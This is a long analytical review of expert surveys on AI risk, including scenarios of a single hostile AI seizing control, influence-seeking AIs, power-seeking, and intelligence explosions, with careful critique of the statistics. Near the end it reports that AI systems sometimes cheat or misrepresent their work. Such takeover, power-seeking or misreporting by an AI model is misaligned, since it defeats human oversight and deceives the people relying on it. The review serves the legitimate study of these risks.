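Even if it were right to rescale the ratings to sum to 100%, one would have to do so for each participant before averaging. Suppose one participant rates centralized at 50 and multipolar and decentralized at 25 each, while a second rates centralized at 50 and the other two at 75 each. Rescaling each participant's ratings gives 50% and 25% for centralized, an average of 37.5%. Averaging the ratings first and then rescaling gives 33%.

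The order of the ratings is more trustworthy than any of these percentages. If 79 people rated each option and their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error for each average would be

$$1.96 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{79}} \approx 5.5 \text{ points}$$

Even if the answers varied as widely as the scale permits, the margin of error would be about 10 points. The 28-point gap between multipolar and centralized is therefore unlikely to come from chance alone. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the 11-point gap between decentralized and centralized. These margins are calculated as if the participants were a random sample, which they weren't, so little can be inferred from them about AI researchers as a whole.

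Multipolar may, however, have scored higher partly because it was the middle option. *Definitions for Conditions*, a reference document for participants, calls it "Moderate Distribution" and places it between "Wide distribution" and "Concentrated". Middle options also scored highest on several other dimensions. "20 to 40 years" got 66, against 42 and 43 for the earlier and later dates. The two moderate takeoffs each got 55, moderate international governance got 49, and moderate improvement in companies' safety governance got 54, all ahead of the extremes. The middle outcomes may really be the most likely, but people who are unsure also tend to avoid extremes, which would produce the same pattern.

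### Kilian's reply to the criticism

Kilian told a forum reader that "the survey is rather ambiguous" and that he had received a lot of feedback. He added that it was his first survey and that he was getting "a Ph.D. on what NOT to do with surveys". In another forum comment, he said a short deadline had kept him from refining the survey as much as he would have liked.

In the call for participants, he admitted that the impact questions were especially vague and hard to judge. He asked people to choose the best or worst option available and told them that "the output will make sense".

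That is a reasonable defense for a scenario exercise. If a rating only serves to place centralized AI in a group of less likely, more dangerous conditions, it hardly matters whether a participant meant 20% or 35%. The ambiguity matters more when the same numbers are used as evidence of what researchers believe, as the authors later did with some of them.

### Whether the ratings show doubts about the standard risk argument

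Kilian and colleagues say the standard AI risk scenario, which they attribute to Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, depends on a fast takeoff. They treat centralized diffusion, with a small group or a single system in a protected program, as a comparable condition. Fast takeoff got a likelihood rating of 45, lower than they had expected, and centralized diffusion got 38. They took this as a sign that researchers were gradually finding flaws in the standard arguments. They also said that belief in a single institution discovering and controlling advanced AI had declined since earlier surveys.

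The ratings are compatible with that reading but give it little support. Detecting a decline requires asking similar people the same question at two times, and this survey ran once. Some researchers were certainly criticizing the standard argument in published debates by then, and the paper cites Ben Garfinkel and Paul Christiano as examples. But the survey didn't ask participants for their reasons. A participant might have given centralized AI a low rating because several companies were already close to one another, without having found a flaw in the argument.

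The rating of 45 for fast takeoff isn't especially low, either. It falls within the "even chance" range and is 12 points higher than the rating for slow takeoff. It would be remarkably high if participants had used the definition in the paper's appendix, a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days. The worksheet's wording, however, was "hours/days/months", and *Definitions for Conditions* has no entry for fast takeoff, though it mentions the hard takeoff scenario under the most advanced level of AI capability. Some participants may therefore have had a transition of several months in mind, so the average can't be tied to one speed.

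Participants also gave high ratings to other parts of the argument. Failure to align AI systems' goals with human ones got 74 for likelihood. Power-seeking by AI systems got 65 for likelihood and 84 for impact, and the authors wrote that the likelihood rating was far higher than they had expected. Human-level AI that can improve itself to superintelligence got 51. People who doubted the whole case for AI risk would probably have given lower ratings. The results fit at least as well with a group that still feared misaligned AI but expected it to come from several developers.

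The participants gave their answers in a different period of AI development, before the release of ChatGPT. Kilian and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper on November 6, 2022, a few weeks before that release. The version in the journal *Futures* appeared in August 2023, at least eight months after the participants answered.

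## Surveys of AI safety researchers on how an AI catastrophe would happen

Kilian and colleagues collected plausibility ratings, which don't convert into probabilities. Two years earlier, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had asked specialists for probabilities in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), but only on the assumption that AI had already caused a catastrophe. The median answer for a takeover by a single hostile AI was between 10% and 12.5%. This isn't the probability that one actor will dominate, because it leaves out every world where one actor dominates and things go well.

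### The scenarios and the answers

The survey went to 135 researchers in August 2020, mostly from organizations that work on AI safety or governance, and 75 of them (56%) answered. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. Such a catastrophe either ends intelligent life from Earth too early or permanently ruins most of its potential for a good future, and it is due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One of the survey's authors gave this definition in a comment on another survey, Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021).

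Respondents then estimated the probability of each of these scenarios:

- "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book: a single AI system with hostile goals "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination", and the future contains very little of what people value.
- Part 2 of *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano: people accidentally train multiple AIs to seek influence. Once the AIs are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
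- Part 1 of the same essay: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence. This excludes cases where either of the scenarios above also occurs.
- War: developments in AI exacerbate a war between humans, which causes a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened without them.
- Misuse: "one or more actors" cause a catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, other than in a war of the kind just described.
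- Other scenarios.

The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

The medians for separate scenarios can't be added to get the median respondent's total. For the three scenarios about misaligned AI (the single system and both parts of Christiano's essay), the medians add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent's total was 50%. A few high answers can raise a person's total, or a group's mean, without moving the median for any one scenario.

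The means don't add up to 100% either. They were 16% for the single system, 16% for influence-seeking AIs, 18% for easy-to-measure goals, at least 15% each for war and misuse, and 25% for "other", for a total of about 105% or more. One possible reason is that Carlier and colleagues asked people not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means may come from slightly different groups. Another is that the scenarios weren't fully mutually exclusive, as the authors acknowledged.

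### Which scenarios have one dominant actor

| Scenario | Mean | Does one actor dominate? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 16% | Yes, an AI |
| Influence-seeking AIs | 16% | Not at first |
| Easy-to-measure goals | 18% | Probably not |
| War | 15–18% | Unclear |
| Misuse | 15–18% | Unclear |
| Other | 25% | Unclear |

Only the first scenario is unipolar by definition, and it requires the AI to become powerful "quickly". Some writers argue that a slow takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage. A respondent who expected that would have had to interpret the definition loosely or choose "other".

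Christiano's Part 2 starts with multiple AIs, so it is the clearest multipolar scenario. But its description ends when humans lose their influence. The AIs might then share power permanently or fight until only one is left.

In the scenario with easy-to-measure goals, people lose control gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* illustrates this with a robot police officer that is programmed to reduce the crime rate and makes it as hard as possible for people to report crimes. If many such systems run different parts of society, none of them needs to dominate the others. A later paper, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), describes a related path to catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions accumulate and erode economic and political structures without anyone having to take over.

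War can't be classified as unipolar or multipolar because the wording describes the cause of the catastrophe and not its aftermath. A war between two powers could leave one victor or no survivors. Extinction fits neither category, since no actor holds power afterward. Misuse is also defined by its cause, and its wording explicitly allows for more than one actor. Astral Codex Ten's examples include terrorists who destroy the world with a new weapon, a dictatorship that uses AI to entrench itself forever, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. Only the dictatorship comes close to a unipolar outcome, and only if it also rules the rest of the world.

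"Other" includes scenarios that respondents described in their own words, most of which had no public write-up. It may also include some catastrophes that result from too little AI. Under a copy of the survey results on LessWrong, a reader asked about a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, had one been built. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made that clear, and one respondent remembered being unsure about them. This war wouldn't fit the "war" scenario, which requires AI to have contributed.

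War, misuse and "other" make up about half of the sum of the means. The unipolar share of catastrophes could therefore range from about 15% (16 out of 105), if none of these catastrophes leaves a dominant actor, to 68% (71 out of 105), if all of them do. It could be higher still if one of Christiano's influence-seeking AIs eventually defeats the rest.

### How much the researchers disagreed

Few respondents thought all the scenarios about equally likely, even though the medians were nearly equal. Sixty-four percent gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less each. If a person's answers add to 100%, that leaves at least 70% for the other three. Every scenario, including the single AI takeover, got 70% or more from at least one respondent.

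For the single AI takeover, a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. The answers were 13 percentage points from the mean on average. Carlier and colleagues offer a useful benchmark for this number. Suppose the respondents belonged to six equal camps, each completely certain of a different scenario. The mean for any scenario would be 1/6, and the average distance from it would be

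$$\frac{1}{6}\left(1-\frac{1}{6}\right)+\frac{5}{6}\left(\frac{1}{6}-0\right)=\frac{10}{36}\approx 28 \text{ percentage points}$$

Disagreement among respondents was a little under half of what total polarization would produce. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

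Part of the disagreement was related to people's jobs. Astral Codex Ten, which describes the full paper behind the published summary, reports that people in government and policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while technical researchers were more concerned about failures to control AI. The difference seemed to be about 10% versus 15%, which is small compared with the differences between individuals.

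Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the single AI takeover since their first year in the field. This is better evidence of a decline than anything in Kilian's survey, though it relies on people remembering what they used to think. But respondents may have lowered the takeover's share of all AI catastrophes without thinking it any less likely to happen. For example, a researcher might start out giving a single AI takeover a 5% chance, having never heard of another kind of AI catastrophe. If she later reads about several others and gives them 15% in total, the takeover's share falls from 100% to 25%, but she still thinks it has a 5% chance of happening. Carlier and colleagues give a similar warning, and point out that nearly all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years.

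### From a share of catastrophes to the chance of a unipolar world

Let $U$ be a unipolar outcome and $C$ an existential catastrophe due to AI. The overall chance of a unipolar outcome is

$$P(U) = P(U \mid C)\,P(C) + P(U \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

The scenario questions only give information about $P(U \mid C)$. The second half of the equation covers every benign singleton.

Researchers' views on how an AI catastrophe would happen can differ from their views on how power will be distributed if it is avoided. Ada, an imaginary researcher, thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and would probably come from many AIs, but she expects that a successful transition would probably lead to a world federation. Ben, also imaginary, fears a single hostile AI but thinks power will almost certainly stay divided if humanity avoids a catastrophe.

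| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 10% | 50% |
| Share of catastrophes that are unipolar | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of a unipolar outcome without a catastrophe | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of a unipolar catastrophe | 2% | 40% |
| Chance of a unipolar outcome overall | 56% | 42.5% |

Ada thinks it more likely than not that one actor will dominate, and Ben does not. But if they were asked only about catastrophes, Ben would look four times as confident as Ada that one actor will dominate.

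The real respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, and thinks 12% of catastrophes would come from a single AI, gives that kind of takeover a 1.2% chance. The same person could consistently put the overall chance of a unipolar outcome at 2% or at 90%. These low numbers therefore don't conflict with the Metaculus forecast of 33% for a singleton.

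The distinction between a benign singleton and a catastrophe is also unclear, because the survey's definition of a catastrophe includes cases where humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential by using AI badly. Two respondents might foresee the same peaceful world government, and one might count it as a catastrophe because it never lets anyone settle other planets.

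### How likely a catastrophe is in the first place

To turn a share of catastrophes into an overall probability, one needs the probability of a catastrophe, and safety researchers disagree about that even more. In May 2021, Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Forty-four replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for two different reasons:

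| Reason | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | about 30% | 20% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | about 40% | 30% |

The answers to these two questions show how much the result can vary when a share of catastrophes is converted into an overall probability, though neither question is about the number of AIs, since one system or a thousand could fail to do what people wanted. For the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, the answers published with comments range from 2% to 96%. If two respondents at these extremes both thought that 16% of such catastrophes would come from a single AI, one would put the chance of a single-AI catastrophe at 0.3% and the other at 15%.

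Bensinger's median was 30%, while Carlier and colleagues found 10%, even though their definition also covers war and misuse and so should have produced the higher number. Differences in who answered explain only part of the gap. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were MIRI staff, and their mean answer to the question about AI systems was 80%. The earlier survey had only one person from MIRI out of 43. But the median in Bensinger's survey was still 26% among people from other organizations. Bensinger also suspected that the earlier survey's answer menu contributed to the gap, because it had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

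In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his survey question about safety research. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organizations (58%) did, though he thought opinion might have shifted since his prediction.

Some respondents mentioned the kind of catastrophe they had in mind. One thought that solving alignment might always make AI less capable, so that competition would lead to doom, a scenario that requires at least two competitors. Another listed nuclear war and other failures of coordination. A third, who gave 98% and 96%, wrote of "instant death and empty optimizers producing paperclips", which is compatible with one AI or several. These comments suggest that people who agree the danger is high can still picture different numbers of actors.

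### Whether an AI could take over at all

Outside the safety community, many experts doubt a premise of the single AI takeover, namely that people would be unable to stop the AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. He emailed about 1,090 people, mainly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). No statement was about whether one AI or many would dominate, but several bear on whether any AI could:

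| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups disagreed most about whether people overstate the risks and whether people could always turn an AI off. They disagreed much less about whether advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Academics in the sample were, on average, only slightly more doubtful than safety researchers that such drives would appear, but they were far more confident that people could always turn an AI off.

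Only ten safety researchers took part, and probably only seven rated the nine statements, because all nine averages match multiples of one-seventh rounded to two decimals. If so, an average of 1.29 means a total of 9 points, so either five people strongly disagreed and two disagreed, or six strongly disagreed and one was neutral. Nobody agreed in either case. Most of the safety researchers also came from the Cambridge fellowship program in which Field ran the survey.

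Field describes two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. He suggests that skeptics may mostly be unfamiliar with safety research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival, were less likely to trust the off switch. But the correlation was only −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers ($0.30^2$). The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field had participants read short passages about AI, including three that warned of the dangers of technology, their views barely changed.

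The tool view doesn't imply a multipolar future, since a government could still use obedient AIs to rule the world. Two of Field's participants emphasized risks other than the single AI scenario. One thought the most pressing risk was unethical corporations rather than an evil AI. The other complained that people attribute catastrophic risk to rogue AI instead of slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons that make military confrontations more likely.

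Safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind considered the question of takeover more directly. For *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the company's alignment team gave their opinions on a list of more than 40 arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky for why AGI is likely to end in disaster. Three of the arguments are close to the idea of a decisive advantage or a multipolar outcome:

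- A sufficiently intelligent system could easily gain overpowering capabilities without relying on human infrastructure. The team lists this among the arguments with the most agreement.
- Humans can't take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences. This is in none of the team's lists of the most agreed, most disputed or most controversial arguments. The one published comment rates it "unclear".
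- Any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people try to play them against each other. This was among the most controversial arguments.

Agreement on the first of these concerns what an unaligned superintelligence could do to humans if it existed, not whether one AI will dominate. Five such systems might each be able to overpower humanity while none could overpower the other four. The agreement also came with qualifications. One member remarked that the claim depended heavily on "sufficiently high", in Yudkowsky's phrase about a system's cognitive powers, and another thought a takeover depended partly on how carefully people monitored the system.

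The team disagreed most with a few other arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument that someone has to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a large task that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In most of the comments, team members objected to the idea that this must be a single, sudden move by a small group, and some preferred regulation or cooperation between AI companies. They were judging whether such an act is necessary, so their answers don't show whether they thought any group would be in a position to carry it out.

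The team acknowledged that people often agreed with an argument as stated but not with its implications for risk, and that they recorded this mixture as "mostly agree" or "unclear". It concluded that it should have collected two separate scores.

The classification of the scenarios in the survey by Carlier and colleagues also depends on whether many agents can behave as one, which is disputed. If influence-seeking AIs could coordinate well enough to act as a single agent, they would form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and Christiano's Part 2 would describe a unipolar catastrophe after all.

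## What AI researchers have said about an intelligence explosion

Outside the safety field, surveys of AI researchers have mostly been about speed. Their organizers asked how soon machines would far surpass humans after reaching human level, and whether AI systems that improve AI would cause an intelligence explosion. In surveys from 2012 to 2023, the overall median probability of a dramatic change was 10% or 20% within two years of human-level AI and between 50% and 80% within thirty years. None of the published results concerns whether one actor would dominate.

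### Superintelligence two or thirty years after human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and received 170 responses (31%). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...".

Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then gave the probability that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". (The online form had "any human" instead of "every human".)

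| Time after HLMI | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 19% | 24 points |
| 30 years | 75% | 62% | 35 points |

Respondents disagreed widely. At least half of them gave 10% or less for two years, so the upper half of the answers must have averaged at least 28% to bring the mean up to 19%. For thirty years, the upper half of the answers were all 75% or more, so a mean of 62% implies that the lower half averaged 49% at most. The standard deviation of 35 points is also large. The most spread-out answers possible with a mean of 62% would come from a group in which everyone said either 0% or 100%, and even their standard deviation would be only

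$$\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38} \approx 0.49$$

or 49 points.

Some of the disagreement was between the four groups that received the questionnaire:

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median, 2 years | Median, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
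| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |

The overall median of 75% on the thirty-year question is well above the median in three of the four groups. It is that high because the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the answers, and people who attend such conferences tend to believe that general AI is worth pursuing now. The most cited authors, who are closer to the mainstream of the field, were evenly split. The groups' answers to the two-year question were much closer, so the low short-term figure depends less on who answered.

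Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts give a low probability to a fast takeoff. In Bostrom's own scheme, though, a two-year takeoff is moderate, and a fast one lasts minutes to days. Any superintelligence that arrives within days also arrives within two years, so a consistent respondent who gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years must have thought a fast takeoff at most 10% likely, and perhaps much less.

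The question also did not specify how superintelligence would arise, so respondents who expected it to come from steady human engineering could give a high probability without expecting an intelligence explosion.

People who thought the subject misguided had reason not to answer the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the first of the conferences, refused to take part and called it biased and "a waste of time". The invitation mentioned that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book on superintelligence, and response rates were highest at the conferences that he or Müller had organized. Müller and Bostrom later pressed 28 people who hadn't responded and got three more answers. These gave no sign that nonrespondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three is a very small sample, and the comparison didn't cover the jump from HLMI to superintelligence.

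### Three questions about explosive progress

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results and compares them with the earlier ones. In 2023, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those with working email addresses. The organizers offered each respondent $50 and kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract people with strong views on the topic. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, according to Korzekwa and coauthors, who published a later version of the paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

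AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had three questions about an intelligence explosion but showed each participant only one of them. The medians for that year therefore come from about 300 people per question, not from all 2,778 participants. In the earlier surveys, each question received between 213 and 386 answers.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
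| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The last two rows resemble the results from the most cited authors in 2013, who gave 5% and 50%, but the questions start from different points. For AI Impacts, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2013 question started from a machine that matches a typical human in most professions, which might be years away from that.

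The stricter definition causes its own problem, because most of an explosion could be over by the time HLMI arrives. Suppose a researcher expects AI to take over AI research in 2035, setting off an explosion, but expects robots to become better than people at every physical task only in 2038. The researcher might then give a low probability for a dramatic speedup in the two years *after* HLMI, even though they are certain there will be one. AI Impacts also told participants to think about whether HLMI was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it, so technology might not speed up much in those two years if companies took that long to put the machines to work.

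At both time horizons, the median was higher for explosive progress than for AI vastly better than humans. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the two groups. But it makes sense if some researchers expect millions of AI workers to speed up technology enormously without any being much smarter than the best humans.

### Whether the explosion argument is "broadly correct"

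The third question set no fixed date for HLMI or superintelligence. Participants read an argument that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times as fast) in under five years. Participants then answered the question "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

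Grace and colleagues report that in all three surveys a majority chose "quite likely", "likely" or "about even chance". Because the median answer was "about even chance", it would be just as accurate to report that at least half of the participants chose that option or a lower one. Only 9% of the 299 people who answered in 2023 chose "quite likely", according to AI Impacts.

The answers aren't straightforward forecasts, either. Grace and colleagues present them as opinions on whether progress will become ten times faster within five years of HLMI, but participants were rating an argument that it only *could*. A participant who was sure such a speedup was possible but thought regulation would probably prevent it should have answered "quite likely". Another might have expected an explosion but found the argument for it poor.

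Even so, the answers fit together reasonably well. The medians for explosive progress were 20% at two years and 80% at thirty. If the probability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time, its value at five years is

$$20 + 60 \times \frac{\ln 5 - \ln 2}{\ln 30 - \ln 2} \approx 40\%$$

which is right at the lower edge of the 41–60% range. Participants as a group seem to have seen an explosion within a few years as a serious possibility that was less likely than not, at least on the two-year question. Grace and colleagues reach much the same conclusion: the median participant didn't expect a rapid acceleration but gave it substantial credence.

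### Why the medians hardly moved

The medians for the explosion questions barely changed in seven years, although the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. These results are consistent because the explosion questions were about what would happen after HLMI, whenever it arrived.

But a median can also stay the same when many people change their minds. Suppose 100 researchers answer the question about the two years after HLMI. Thirty say 10%, forty say 20% and thirty say 50%. A year later, 19 of those who said 10% have switched to 90%. The median is still 20%, although the mean has risen from 26% to about 41%. People also tend to choose round numbers, which makes small changes in the median even less likely.

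A fourth survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio covered it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organizers contacted 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analyzed 1,580 of them. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042. Portfolio gives no figures for the intelligence explosion questions, so its article doesn't show whether their medians remained stable. The median probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, which had been steady, rose from 5% to 10%.

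Since then, the assumption that AI does nearly all research has come closer to being true. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. According to measurements by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work under only general human supervision by August 2026, up from 1% in March.

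This shouldn't automatically change anyone's answer about the explosion argument, since participants had to judge what would follow *if* AI did nearly all the research. Evidence about the strength of the feedback loop is more relevant. Chan and colleagues discuss a quantity $r$, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if $r$ is below 1, stays steady if $r$ equals 1 and accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Estimates from past AI progress are between 1.2 and 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, well within the five years AI Impacts asked about.

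That calculation is about progress in AI, while the survey question was about technological progress in general, which may also be slowed by the need for laboratory experiments and new factories. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence preliminary. They don't know, for example, whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the feedback loop. They judge that productivity gains haven't reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Researchers who answered in 2016 or 2022 had much less evidence of this kind, so their median answers are a poor guide to what they would say today.

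### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had worked at one before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

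Under the interviewers' definition, an intelligence explosion must reach a point where it no longer needs human intervention. They then asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?" They didn't ask for a probability or set a deadline, so the answers can't be compared with AI Impacts' medians.

Twenty of the 25 researchers identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

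Many of them nevertheless doubted that there would be an explosion. Sixteen of the 25 interviews contain technical objections to explosive growth. Since 20 people named automated AI research as one of the most urgent risks, at least 11 must have done both (20 + 16 − 25 = 11). The two views are compatible, since one can worry about a fast and poorly supervised process without expecting explosive growth.

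The 80% figure probably overstates concern among AI researchers generally. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% accepted. They found some of the invitees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", others at workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and the rest through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training program. Researchers who had never thought about self-improving AI were unlikely to be invited. The interviewers also looked for people who disagreed with one another, which makes the study more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion.

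### What laboratory staff and academics disagreed about

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles and to be skeptical of explosive growth. One company researcher expected that a model very good at coding would already be almost good enough for AI research. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of the field, partly because even experts can't recognize such an idea in advance.

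This reflects a distinction that 15 of the 25 interviewees made in some form, between having good research ideas and carrying them out. Most expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two argued that AI systems can easily produce many ideas, but that the difficulty is picking out the few worth testing. If AI can't do this, human judgment remains the bottleneck however quickly AI runs the experiments. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, and data in five.

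The two sides also explained each other's views. A researcher with experience at a leading company thought his colleagues had been persuaded by seeing confident objections repeatedly turn out to be false. Academics pointed to decades of unkept promises about AI. One said that people who bring up an intelligence explosion at a university risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also noted that believers are more likely to join the companies, and skeptics added that companies have investors to impress.

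Each explanation gives some reason to discount one group, but neither shows who is right. Company researchers see unpublished results, which helps them judge how well AI does research today. It helps them less in judging whether a feedback loop would overcome limits that no one has reached yet. The division between the groups also wasn't complete, since one company researcher expected gradual change and criticized the idea that somebody will suddenly get self-improvement working one day.

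The disagreement affects how to read AI Impacts' surveys. According to Portfolio, the organizers of the fourth survey think leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its participants. If company researchers are more inclined to expect an explosion, a sample with more of them would probably have given higher answers.

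The counts from the interviews are approximate. Field alone grouped the remarks into themes, with no second reader to check his grouping, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for its charts. The paper also reports in one place that all but one participant accepted that AI could improve itself autonomously, but in another that two clearly rejected the idea.

Some participants may have changed their minds since. When the interviewers asked what would change their minds, the most common answer was better coding by AI. One professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Chan and colleagues report that AI can now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and that in some situations it predicts better than experts which research ideas will work. The second finding is early evidence against the view that only people can pick out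 good ideas. But they report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work.

### Whether anyone asked about dominance

Müller and Bostrom didn't ask who would control superintelligence or how many superintelligent systems there would be. Their last question about AI was whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be good or bad for humanity, with five options from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents could choose "extremely good" whether they expected a benevolent world government or a peaceful balance among many countries.

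Müller and Bostrom also describe two earlier surveys. One took place at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011, where Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, handed out an anonymous paper form. Thirty-five people returned it, a response rate of 41%. Müller and Bostrom report the answers to its first question, on when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050. They report no question or result about a singleton, though their summary is too short to rule out that the form included such a question.

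In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and some of them answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half considered the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". This question is closer to one about dominance than anything in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, but it did not specify how many machines would be in charge.

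In 2023, AI Impacts asked survey participants a related question: how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would "take actions to attain power". Of the eleven possible traits in the question, this was the only one for which the median answer was below an even chance. Participants who thought it likely weren't necessarily predicting that any system would succeed, or that only one would.

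None of the 14 questions in Field and colleagues' interview guide was about one dominant actor, but some participants raised the subject themselves. In six interviews, researchers worried that whichever company, country or group first automated AI research could use it to advance too fast for anyone else to catch up. One former company researcher feared a "winner-take-all" contest that would give the winner permanent control over the future of AI development. The paper's abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, although participants raised the risk of worsening other dangers and the risk of outrunning human control about three times as often each.

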